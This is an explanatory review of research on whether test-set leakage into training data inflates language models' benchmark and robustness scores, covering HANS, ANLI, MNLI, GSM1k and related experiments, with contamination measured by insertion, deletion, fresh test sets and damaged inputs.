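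Magar and Schwartz provide indirect evidence from an NLI set and sentiment data. Their memorisation test resembles a zero-shot prompt, because BERT fills in the label in the same format as the leaked text. Memorisation was usually higher than exploitation, which measures how much the leak helps after fine-tuning. But exploitation was higher when the leak came early in training, so fine-tuning can evidently draw on labels that the model doesn't produce when asked directly.

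More recent work shows why the result could go in either direction. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on up to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a collection of competition maths problems. They then fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training problems. Fine-tuning made the test solutions more probable under the model when pretraining had included fewer than ten copies, and less probable when it had included more than ten. It mostly improved the models' predictions on altered problems they had never seen, so they were learning the task while forgetting the leaked solutions.

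Prompted models often have further training after pretraining, which could change how much of a leak's effect is visible. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared clean and contaminated models after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It found that the two methods expose a leak in different ways, and that testing only the pretrained model can hide the full effect.

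### Changes of wording and format

Researchers usually insert test items in the same format they later test, but leaked items may be in a different format. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and others as complete sentences with the right word filled in. When they used the fill-in format to test items inserted as multiple-choice questions, the model was less accurate than on items it had never seen, and its accuracy fell further as the number of inserted copies rose.

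Rewording questions can remove the benefit of training on them. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions with their answers did no better than chance on the originals. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, gains on MATH disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers.

*CleanScore* (2026), which also planted test items in training data, found the opposite pattern. Comparing scores on original and reworded items failed to detect between about half and all of the resulting effect, because the effect was not tied to the exact wording. One model had learned nearly a fifth of the leaked items, yet it did slightly better on the reworded versions. Good performance on reworded items therefore does not prove that the originals had no effect.

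Training on one test item can also help a model answer others that share its text. ELLie, a test of sentences with omitted words, reuses the same opening sentence in several items. Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted some items from these groups into the training data and held back others. Models trained without any inserted items scored close to zero, while models trained with them answered more than half of the held-back items correctly. The researchers concluded that they couldn't use ELLie to measure dilution. Bordt and colleagues removed near-duplicate questions to avoid this problem.

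### Removing leaked items and retraining

Researchers can also delete leaked items from a real corpus and retrain the model, which measures the effect of an actual leak rather than an inserted one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes such a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers searched the training data for pages containing a HellaSwag question with at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. They did the same for MMLU, using only the last sentence of each question. The original model had scored 77.9% on HellaSwag and 51.8% on MMLU, and neither score fell after retraining.

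This is good evidence that the deleted text had not inflated those two scores. By contrast, Llama 3's developers compared overlapping items with clean ones and estimated that leakage might have added up to 14 points on HellaSwag. Both results could be right, since the two models had different training data. But the results would also differ if HellaSwag's overlapping items were easier than its clean ones, which would inflate the Llama 3 estimate but not a comparison based on retraining.

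Many of the deleted passages were false matches, and reworded copies would have stayed in the data because a removal test can only delete what its search finds. Jiang and colleagues also deleted documents that matched test items, using several n-gram rules. Scores followed no clear pattern and sometimes stayed about the same after the filter removed more than 30% of all tokens. This suggests that the filters mostly removed harmless text.

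For HANS, the equivalent would be to delete the file from a corpus that contains it and retrain a model large enough to do well on the test. Nobody has published that experiment.

### Similar images in CLIP's training data

A similar dispute arose over CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify an image zero-shot by choosing the label whose text fits it best. It lost far less accuracy on shifted test sets, such as sketches of the same objects, than classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but its huge training set might have contained many images like those in the tests.

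In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed every training image that was more similar to the shifted test sets than ImageNet's images were, then retrained CLIP. Performance did not drop significantly, and the retrained models still generalised far better than ImageNet classifiers with matching performance, so close resemblance to the test images could not explain CLIP's robustness.

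Their second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), trained CLIP only on natural photographs and compared it with models trained on equally large sets that included renditions, meaning drawings, paintings and other depictions. Without renditions in its training data, CLIP did much worse on test sets of renditions at every scale tested. Replacing 13 or 16 million photographs with renditions hardly affected accuracy on natural images.

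The two findings are compatible because the studies removed different amounts of data. The first removed the nearest matches but left many other drawings from which CLIP could learn what drawings look like, while the second removed nearly all drawings.

Neither study was about copied test items. A labeled copy raises *c* by supplying one answer, whereas a million unrelated sketches raise *a*, the accuracy without memory, by teaching a skill that also works on new sketches. That skill is real, but it doesn't show that CLIP could handle a style of image it had never seen. Likewise, a language model may do well on HANS because its training text contained many ordinary sentences in which swapping subject and object changes the meaning, and deleting the HANS file would not remove that ability.

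### HANS, ANLI, PAWS and contrast sets

Most insertion experiments used independent questions, but HANS has 1,000 examples from each of its 30 templates. All the examples from a template have the same label, so one copy of HANS contains each pairing of template and label 1,000 times. The ELLie result suggests that this repetition could help even on unseen items. A single copy of HANS might therefore affect scores more than a single copy of MMLU did in the Hubble models.

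The file's labels, however, may differ from the answers the prompt requires, and the WinoGrande results show that such a format mismatch can cancel or reverse the benefit. Field order also matters, because a GPT-style model isn't trained to predict the label from the two sentences if the file puts the label first. Magar and Schwartz saw similar results with the label first, but they used BERT, which processes text in both directions.

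Code-davinci-002's uneven scores on HANS suggest that it had not learned all the templates from the file, though it may have learned some.

ANLI's items are more independent, so the results from ordinary benchmarks apply more directly. One copy in the pretraining data would probably raise accuracy only a little, especially if the model had a long training run. Several copies could raise it a good deal, because the items are hard by design. As with HANS, the effect could be smaller if the labels in the file differ from those in the prompt.

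The Hubble corpus includes PAWS sentences, but only one from each of the chosen paraphrase pairs, and without labels. With as few as four copies of a sentence in the corpus, the models assigned it a higher probability than its paraphrase more often than chance, which shows that they memorized wording. The experiment did not test whether this exposure helps a model judge paraphrases.

For contrast sets, the best evidence comes from WinoGrande, whose items come in pairs that differ slightly and have opposite answers. Wei, Godbole and colleagues added only one item from each pair to the training data. Their models then did worse on the other item than on pairs left out entirely. Leaked originals from BoolQ could lower a model's score on the edited questions in the same way. A leak could explain code-davinci-002's small BoolQ gap only if the edited questions had also leaked, in enough copies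 to outweigh this effect.

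## Newly written test sets

A model can't have memorised test items written after its training data was collected, so new items are the most direct check on whether a leak explains the prompted models' small robustness gaps. Researchers would write a new test set as similar as possible to the old challenge set, then test a prompted model and a fine-tuned baseline on both. If a leak had inflated the prompted model's old score, that model should lose more accuracy on the new items than the baseline does.

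### Comparing the two drops

The calculation needs four accuracies:

difference of drops = (prompted old − prompted new) − (fine-tuned old − fine-tuned new).

The example below uses the published HANS scores for code-davinci-002 and RoBERTa. The scores on the new items are invented.

| Model | Published HANS | New items | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-davinci-002, prompted | 75.3 | 68.0 | 7.3 |
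| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI | 77.1 | 75.0 | 2.1 |

The drop for code-davinci-002 is 5.2 points larger than RoBERTa's. RoBERTa's drop suggests that the new items are about 2.1 points harder, and the extra 5.2 points are the estimated effect of the leak. That effect would explain a little over half of the 9.7-point difference between the two models' robustness gaps. Without the leak, code-davinci-002 would score 70.1% on HANS, and its gap would be 7.5 points instead of 2.3, still smaller than RoBERTa's 12.0.

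MNLI may have leaked too, so a complete test needs new ordinary items as well as new challenge items. If code-davinci-002 lost 3 points more than RoBERTa on new MNLI items, its MNLI score without the leak would be 74.6% and its gap would shrink again, to 4.5 points.

Someone who tested only code-davinci-002 would attribute all 7.3 points to the leak, although 2.1 of them came from harder items. New items can also be easier than the old ones, which hides a leak. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a model that scores 72% on an old benchmark and 60% on a new one. The drop is 12 points, but other models that score 60% on the new benchmark would be expected to score 37% on the old one, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

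Their method fits a curve through the scores of 20 reference models on both benchmarks, then uses it to predict a model's old score from its new one. This avoids a weakness of simple subtraction, which assumes that harder items lower every model's score by the same number of points. The score of a baseline that is already close to guessing can't fall much further, so its drop would understate the extra difficulty.

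Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had fine-tuned on benchmark items or reworded versions of them. With newly generated items as the comparison, the method detected 98% of the contaminated models. The best method that looks for traces of the items themselves detected 71%.

BERT is a safer baseline than RoBERTa because it predates the challenge sets. If RoBERTa had also memorised some HANS items, its accuracy would drop on the new set both because the items were harder and because memorised answers no longer helped. Subtracting that drop from the prompted model's would then underestimate the effect of memorisation.

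The difference of drops combines the chance errors in all four scores. If the items and the two models' errors are independent, 1,000 new HANS items would leave it uncertain by about four points either way. For the BoolQ contrast set, with 339 old questions and 339 new ones, the uncertainty would be about nine points. A leak would have to add 9.5 points to explain that result, so the test could barely detect an effect that size. The true uncertainty is probably a little smaller, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong.

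### Why the new items must match the old ones

Two test sets that seem to measure the same weakness can give very different scores. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and tested it on two groups of sentence pairs with high word overlap and no entailment. It got 56.2% right on pairs from HANS and 93.6% on pairs from MNLI's own development set in which the premise contains more than 80% of the hypothesis's words. The smaller version of BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5% on the same two groups.

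Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI. One is the passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers". Another is "probably", as in "Probably the artists saw the authors", which doesn't entail that the artists saw the authors. A model that hasn't learned how "probably" changes a sentence's meaning will fail on such items even if it doesn't rely on word overlap.

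New HANS items need the same constructions as the originals, in the same proportions. Suppose a researcher instead used natural sentence pairs with high overlap as the "fresh" version. RoBERTa would gain about 37 points on the non-entailment items. If a prompted model gained 15, the difference of drops would be −15 − (−37), or about 22 points, which would look like a large leak even if nothing had leaked. The baseline corrects for items that are harder or easier for all models, but not for items that are hard in a different way.

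*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner et al., 2024) sets four conditions for a new test set to match an old one. Models that predate the old set's release must do equally well on both sets. Measured by their embeddings, the new items must be about as similar to one another as the old items are. The last two conditions are that neither a trained classifier nor people can tell old items from new ones.

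Haimes and colleagues met all four conditions for one category of TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to elicit common misconceptions from models. People who saw two old questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The researchers then tested 20 models, some of which scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. For GPT-4, the difference was 11.1 points.

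The check with older models was fairly imprecise. The scores of one such model, davinci-002, differed by 3.3 points between the two sets, with a margin of error of 8 points, so the check could have missed a sizeable difference in difficulty. Old models are also weak, and scores from a model that is mostly guessing can't show which set is harder. BERT would be a more useful control for HANS's lexical-overlap items, where its scores vary widely between training runs but are often well above zero.

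Haimes and colleagues had to leave out the adversarial part of TruthfulQA because its makers had kept only questions that a particular version of GPT-3 got wrong, and that version is no longer available. ANLI has the same problem because its writers were trying to fool particular copies of BERT and RoBERTa. New items written without those copies to test against would probably be easier for RoBERTa than the published ones. RoBERTa's score would rise for that reason alone, and the difference of drops would again suggest a leak that never happened.

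### A maths benchmark written twice

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitate the public school maths benchmark GSM8K.

Human writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve, and wrote new ones that took the same number, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the two answers differed. This cut 2,108 problems to 1,419, and a quality audit left 1,375. The researchers then dropped another 170 to make the answers about as large as those in GSM8K.

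People shown four old problems and one new one identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set may be slightly easier.

Almost every size and version of Phi and Mistral did worse on the new problems, by up to about 8 points. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models scored higher on the new problems. This contrast makes the result convincing, because harder problems would have lowered every model's score. The reasoning is the same as for the difference of drops, but applied only to prompted models.

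A drop can also have causes other than leaked problems. Zhang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 between the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems and the size of its drop, which suggests that memorisation played a part but leaves much unexplained. Two versions of Mixtral assigned the text the highest and lowest probabilities, yet their drops were similar. Llemma, a family of maths models, was trained on a few GSM8K problems but had almost no drop.

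The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained on data resembling the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it. Developers could have done the same with HANS. A large difference between the drops in score would show that the prompted model's published score was too high, but showing that test items had leaked would require other evidence, such as a search of the training data.

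The absence of a drop also doesn't prove that nothing leaked. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral protected only its largest model from contamination. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Such leakage hardly matters to the dispute about robustness, because if a prompted model does as well on new HANS items as on the published ones, its HANS score fairly measures its ability even if the whole file was in its training data.

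Newly written test sets also become less reliable over time, because their problems may enter training data. Scale AI kept GSM1k private at first but promised to release it by June 2025, and to test commercial models it had to send the problems to their developers. Models trained since then need to be tested on another new set.

### New HANS items from old and new templates

HANS is much easier to re-create because it is built from templates. Zhou and Tan (2021) did this in *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* to study whether written explanations help a model learn NLI. They used 118 templates, since each of HANS's thirty sentence types has several variants, and added nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that HANS doesn't use. One of their new premises is "the administrators near the penciller supported the lyricist".

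The templates and the vocabulary are each split into parts used in training and parts held out. The four combinations, with 300 test examples per template, distinguish a model that has memorized particular sentences from one that has learned the pattern behind them and can apply it to new words.

A prompted model could learn either of these from a leaked HANS file. The table gives the expected results after subtracting the baseline's drop.

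| New items | Prompted model memorised single items | Prompted model learned the templates | No leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words in published templates | Accuracy falls | Little change | Little change |
| New templates | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Little change |

Refilling the published templates is therefore not enough. A model that had learned all thirty sentence types from a leaked file would pass that test, although it might fail on a sentence type that its training data didn't contain. But new templates are harder to match to the old ones, because a new construction may be difficult for reasons unrelated to leakage, as the passive and "probably" were for RoBERTa.

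Zhou and Tan tested only BERT, which they trained on examples from the templates. They also had it write explanations, in which the phrase "we do not know" marks a non-entailment. BERT wrongly left out the phrase more often when the templates were new than when only the words were new. This suggests that what it learned was partly tied to the templates. A prompted model that had trained on a HANS file might show the same pattern.

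No published study appears to have compared a prompted model with an MNLI-trained baseline on regenerated HANS items. Zhou and Tan's dataset has been public since 2021, so testing a current model would require generating new sentences. Ordinary words such as "plumber" would be better than rare ones such as "penciller", which could lower the two models' scores by different amounts.

### ChatGPT on data from 2022

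Another approach is to use existing datasets released after a model's training data ends. In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, whose training data reportedly ran to 2021, on two datasets from 2022. They used 331 product reviews from Flipkart, an Indian online shop, and 100 cases from DDXPlus, in which a model picks one of 50 possible diagnoses.

One study compared ChatGPT with several models, including DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. ChatGPT and DeBERTa both had an F1 score of 60.6 on a set of reviews. On a set of medical cases, ChatGPT scored 20.2 and DeBERTa 4.5, where guessing would give about 4.

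ChatGPT had been well ahead on older, public challenge sets. It misclassified 39.9% of the altered film reviews in AdvGLUE, while DeBERTa misclassified 66.9%. This lead disappeared on the new product reviews from Flipkart. A leak could explain the change, but so could the type of review. The AdvGLUE reviews contain typos and distracting text, while the Flipkart reviews are ordinary, so ChatGPT could be better at handling such tricks and no better at judging ordinary reviews.

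The researchers would have needed an older set of ordinary reviews to tell these explanations apart, and they acknowledge that they made no comparison with data from before 2021. They also note that product reviews and medical questions are common online, so ChatGPT had probably seen plenty of similar text. The DeBERTa model they used was trained on NLI rather than sentiment or diagnosis, so it wasn't a fine-tuned baseline for either task. The results show that ChatGPT could do some new tasks without having seen the test items, but they can't be used to estimate how much leaks had raised its scores on the old ones.

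### Removing nouns and shuffling words

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made the most direct attempt so far to separate leaked data from other explanations in NLI. In November 2026 they tested eight language models, alongside fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa, on damaged versions of MNLI, ANLI and other test sets. For example, they removed all the nouns or shuffled the words. A person often can't tell whether the premise of a damaged item entails the hypothesis, but the models still get many items right.

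A model might recognise a damaged item because it saw the original in training, or it might use cues that survive the damage. MNLI's crowd workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "not" or "never", so a model can guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each one kept:

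*R* = 100 × (damaged score − chance) / (undamaged score − chance).

On MNLI, removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy from 90.8% to 73.3%. Chance is 33.3%, so *R* is 40.0 / 57.5, or 70%. On ANLI's first round, its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 42.5%, so *R* is only 23%.

These accuracies include a correction for models favouring a single answer, as they often do on damaged text. Meta's Muse Glimmer, for example, gave the same answer to 96% of the MNLI items without nouns. Where a model's answer scores were available, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score before choosing the highest. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised *R* on MNLI from 22% to 49%.

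The table shows undamaged accuracy, without the correction, and the share kept after removing nouns. The ANLI figures average its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI share kept | ANLI accuracy | ANLI share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
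| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

Every model that answers directly kept 36 to 72% on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, did not follow this pattern, but its scores come from only 400 items per task. Shuffling the words widened the contrast. The four open models in the table, from Qwen3.8 to Muse Glimmer, kept 32 to 52% on MNLI and an average of 2 to 18% across the ANLI rounds.

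Prompted models had no general advantage over fine-tuned ones here. Fine-tuned RoBERTa kept slightly more than any prompted model on MNLI and a middling share on ANLI. On RTE, however, the open prompted models kept 29 to 40%, compared with RoBERTa's 19%.

### Looking for a link with training data

If memorization explained why models cope with damaged MNLI items, the models should keep more of their accuracy on damaged items that were in their training data. The researchers found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round in OLMo's training data, 71% of those from the second and 34% of those from the third, but only 21% of MNLI's premises. The models therefore had more exposure to the text of ANLI, but they kept less of their accuracy on it.

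Min-K%++ gave similar results. The larger OLMo 3 model had its highest average scores on the first two ANLI rounds, at −1.07 and −1.03, compared with −1.88 for MNLI. Qwen3.8 did not show this pattern. The high OLMo scores are probably due to ANLI's premises coming from Wikipedia.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then compared items whose premises they had found with the remaining items. They tested the four open models on MNLI and each ANLI round with five kinds of damage, which gave 80 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in seven of these, and chance alone would produce about four. The differences went in both directions and averaged −0.8 points, so familiar premises gave no clear protection.

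These comparisons cover only familiar premises, because the search found too few hypotheses to compare separately. The search covered the data for OLMo 2, not OLMo 3, and would have missed reworded or reformatted copies.

The researchers also tested a more specific prediction about shortcuts. They trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone, and it got 54.3% of MNLI items right but only 42 to 43% of ANLI items. The MNLI items it got right should contain useful cues. When the researchers removed nouns, accuracy fell less on these items than on the others, by a margin of 7.5 points for the larger OLMo 3 model and 4.0 for the smaller one. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words such as "not", accuracy fell more on these items than on the others.

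The pattern was clear for Qwen3.8 and the two OLMo models but mostly absent for the models that companies host. GPT-4o even lost 9.2 points more on the items with cues when the nouns were missing. Nobody outside those companies knows what the models trained on, so they could still have memorised MNLI.

### The 368 new items

For their strongest test, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items. They took the premises from Wikipedia text that appeared after 1 September 2026 and dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive words with OLMo's training data. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, which were not part of the test, wrote the hypotheses for most items.

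The models wrote 168 items using MNLI's instructions and examples. They wrote another 148 with instructions to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 items pair an early version of a sentence in a new Wikipedia article with its current version. The hypothesis-only classifier got 65.5% of the MNLI-style items right but only 41.9% of the items written to avoid cues, so the instructions reduced the cues.

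The table gives the range of *R* across the language models. Grok 4.7 did not take the test with only nouns and verbs.

| Damage | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When nouns were removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the other items. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested kept less of it on the MNLI-style items. The items were new, so memorization can't explain either result, but cues in words such as "not" can explain both.

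Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that models do well on damaged MNLI items because of dataset shortcuts, not memorisation. In support of this reading, RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI after fine-tuning on the training examples, which have the same cues as the test items.

The language models' scores are another reason to doubt that memory was necessary. With nouns removed, every language model kept more of its accuracy on the new MNLI-style items than on MNLI, by 4 to 16 points. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the classifier's scores suggest that the new items have stronger cues. Memory could still have helped somewhat on MNLI.

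The new items have other weaknesses. Fourteen volunteers, none a native English speaker, checked the labels, and most items had only one checker. Agreement was good on the 32 items that had several checkers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement). The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues.

The study's main limitation for the dispute about prompted models is that it measures accuracy on sentences without nouns, rather than the robustness gap on HANS. A small gap on HANS is a good sign, because a model has to understand the sentences to answer correctly. High accuracy without nouns is closer to a warning, since it suggests that the model doesn't need the sentences' full meaning. A model could both rely on cues in MNLI and have memorised HANS.

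The study includes neither HANS nor any contrast sets. It reports scores on the new items only for the language models, so their drops can't be compared with those of a fine-tuned baseline. All eight models got at least 98% of the undamaged new MNLI-style items right, far more than on MNLI. The new items are easier, partly because the researchers kept only those on which the checkers agreed with the intended label. A baseline is necessary because this difference in difficulty could hide a considerable leak in MNLI.

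The undamaged ANLI scores are relevant to the dispute because most of these newer prompted models beat a RoBERTa model trained on ANLI's own examples, while early prompted models had no advantage on ANLI. OLMo 3 32B scored 61.6% to RoBERTa's 56.1%, even though the search had found few of ANLI's longer hypotheses in OLMo's data. Leaked test items therefore probably do not explain OLMo's lead, but training examples of the task or the selection of items that fooled RoBERTa may have contributed.

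### Invented languages and invented facts

Researchers can also avoid leaks by using made-up languages instead of natural text. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares prompting and fine-tuning on such languages. Each language is a set of rules for building strings of symbols. One rule, for instance, produces either "3 1" or "1 2 3", and higher-level rules combine such pieces into longer strings.

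Researchers gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same example strings either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They considered a model to have learned the language if it assigned higher probabilities to new correct strings than to strings with one error, and they scored this as an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on the language the models had learned. With 512 examples, every fine-tuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting with up to 32 examples varied much more between models, with an average AUC of 0.78 for the Qwen models but only 0.59 for Llama 3.

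The researchers then changed one to five of the rules, so that "1 2 3" became "1 3 2", for example. The two methods performed about the same on these related languages, and both did well only on the language with one changed rule.

Fine-tuning started higher than prompting on the original language and ended at about the same level on the changed ones, so it lost more accuracy. By the measure used for HANS, prompting would have the smaller robustness gap, even though it was no better on the changed languages and no leak was involved. Code-davinci-002's HANS result looks similar, since its starting score on MNLI was also low.

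Prompting also depended more than fine-tuning on the choice of symbols, and did worst with tokens that were rare in pretraining, even when the rules stayed the same. In a separate test on MNLI, Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better than prompting on both the training genres and new ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did much better than the other models with either method. The researchers suspect that it was trained on MNLI, though they offer no direct evidence beyond the dates.

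In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that prompting clearly outperformed fine-tuning on a different kind of task. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them.

One test used facts about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The model was given only the description and had to pick the director's name from four options. With the facts in the prompt, accuracy was nearly perfect. After fine-tuning on the facts, it was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model always chose names that had followed a description in its training examples. This dataset was already public, but the model scored near chance without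 the facts, so a leak is unlikely.

Other tests used nonsense words. Given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", it had to infer that all troff are yomp. Prompting was better on both, though its lead on the reversed comparisons was smaller than it had been with the celebrities. In a larger invented world of 110 categories, prompting had a moderate lead overall but almost none on categories for which the model had only one fact.

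Fine-tuning improved greatly when Lampinen and colleagues had the model write out conclusions from the facts and added them to the training data. With these additions, fine-tuning often matched or beat prompting. Fine-tuning was therefore weaker partly because the original training examples left these conclusions unstated, a problem that better data could fix.

The two studies reach different conclusions about which method generalises better, probably because they test different abilities. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model had learned the form of a string, while Lampinen and colleagues, who used only one model, tested whether it could use a fact in a new way. HANS requires some of both, because a model has to parse the sentence and then work out what follows from it.

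HANS was designed to expose models that rely on a shortcut, such as word overlap, that works on thousands of training examples but fails on the test. The made-up languages and facts in these two studies contain no such misleading pattern, so they can't show whether prompting protects a model from it.

Invented material also keeps a large model from using much of its knowledge, such as its knowledge of English word order, which is little help with strings of digits. That knowledge is a legitimate reason for a small gap on HANS. Unfamiliar words may hurt prompting in particular. In an early trial, Lampinen and colleagues found that replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense lowered prompting's accuracy. New HANS sentences made from common English words would let the model use its knowledge, and the fine-tuned baseline would still get the misleading pattern from MNLI.
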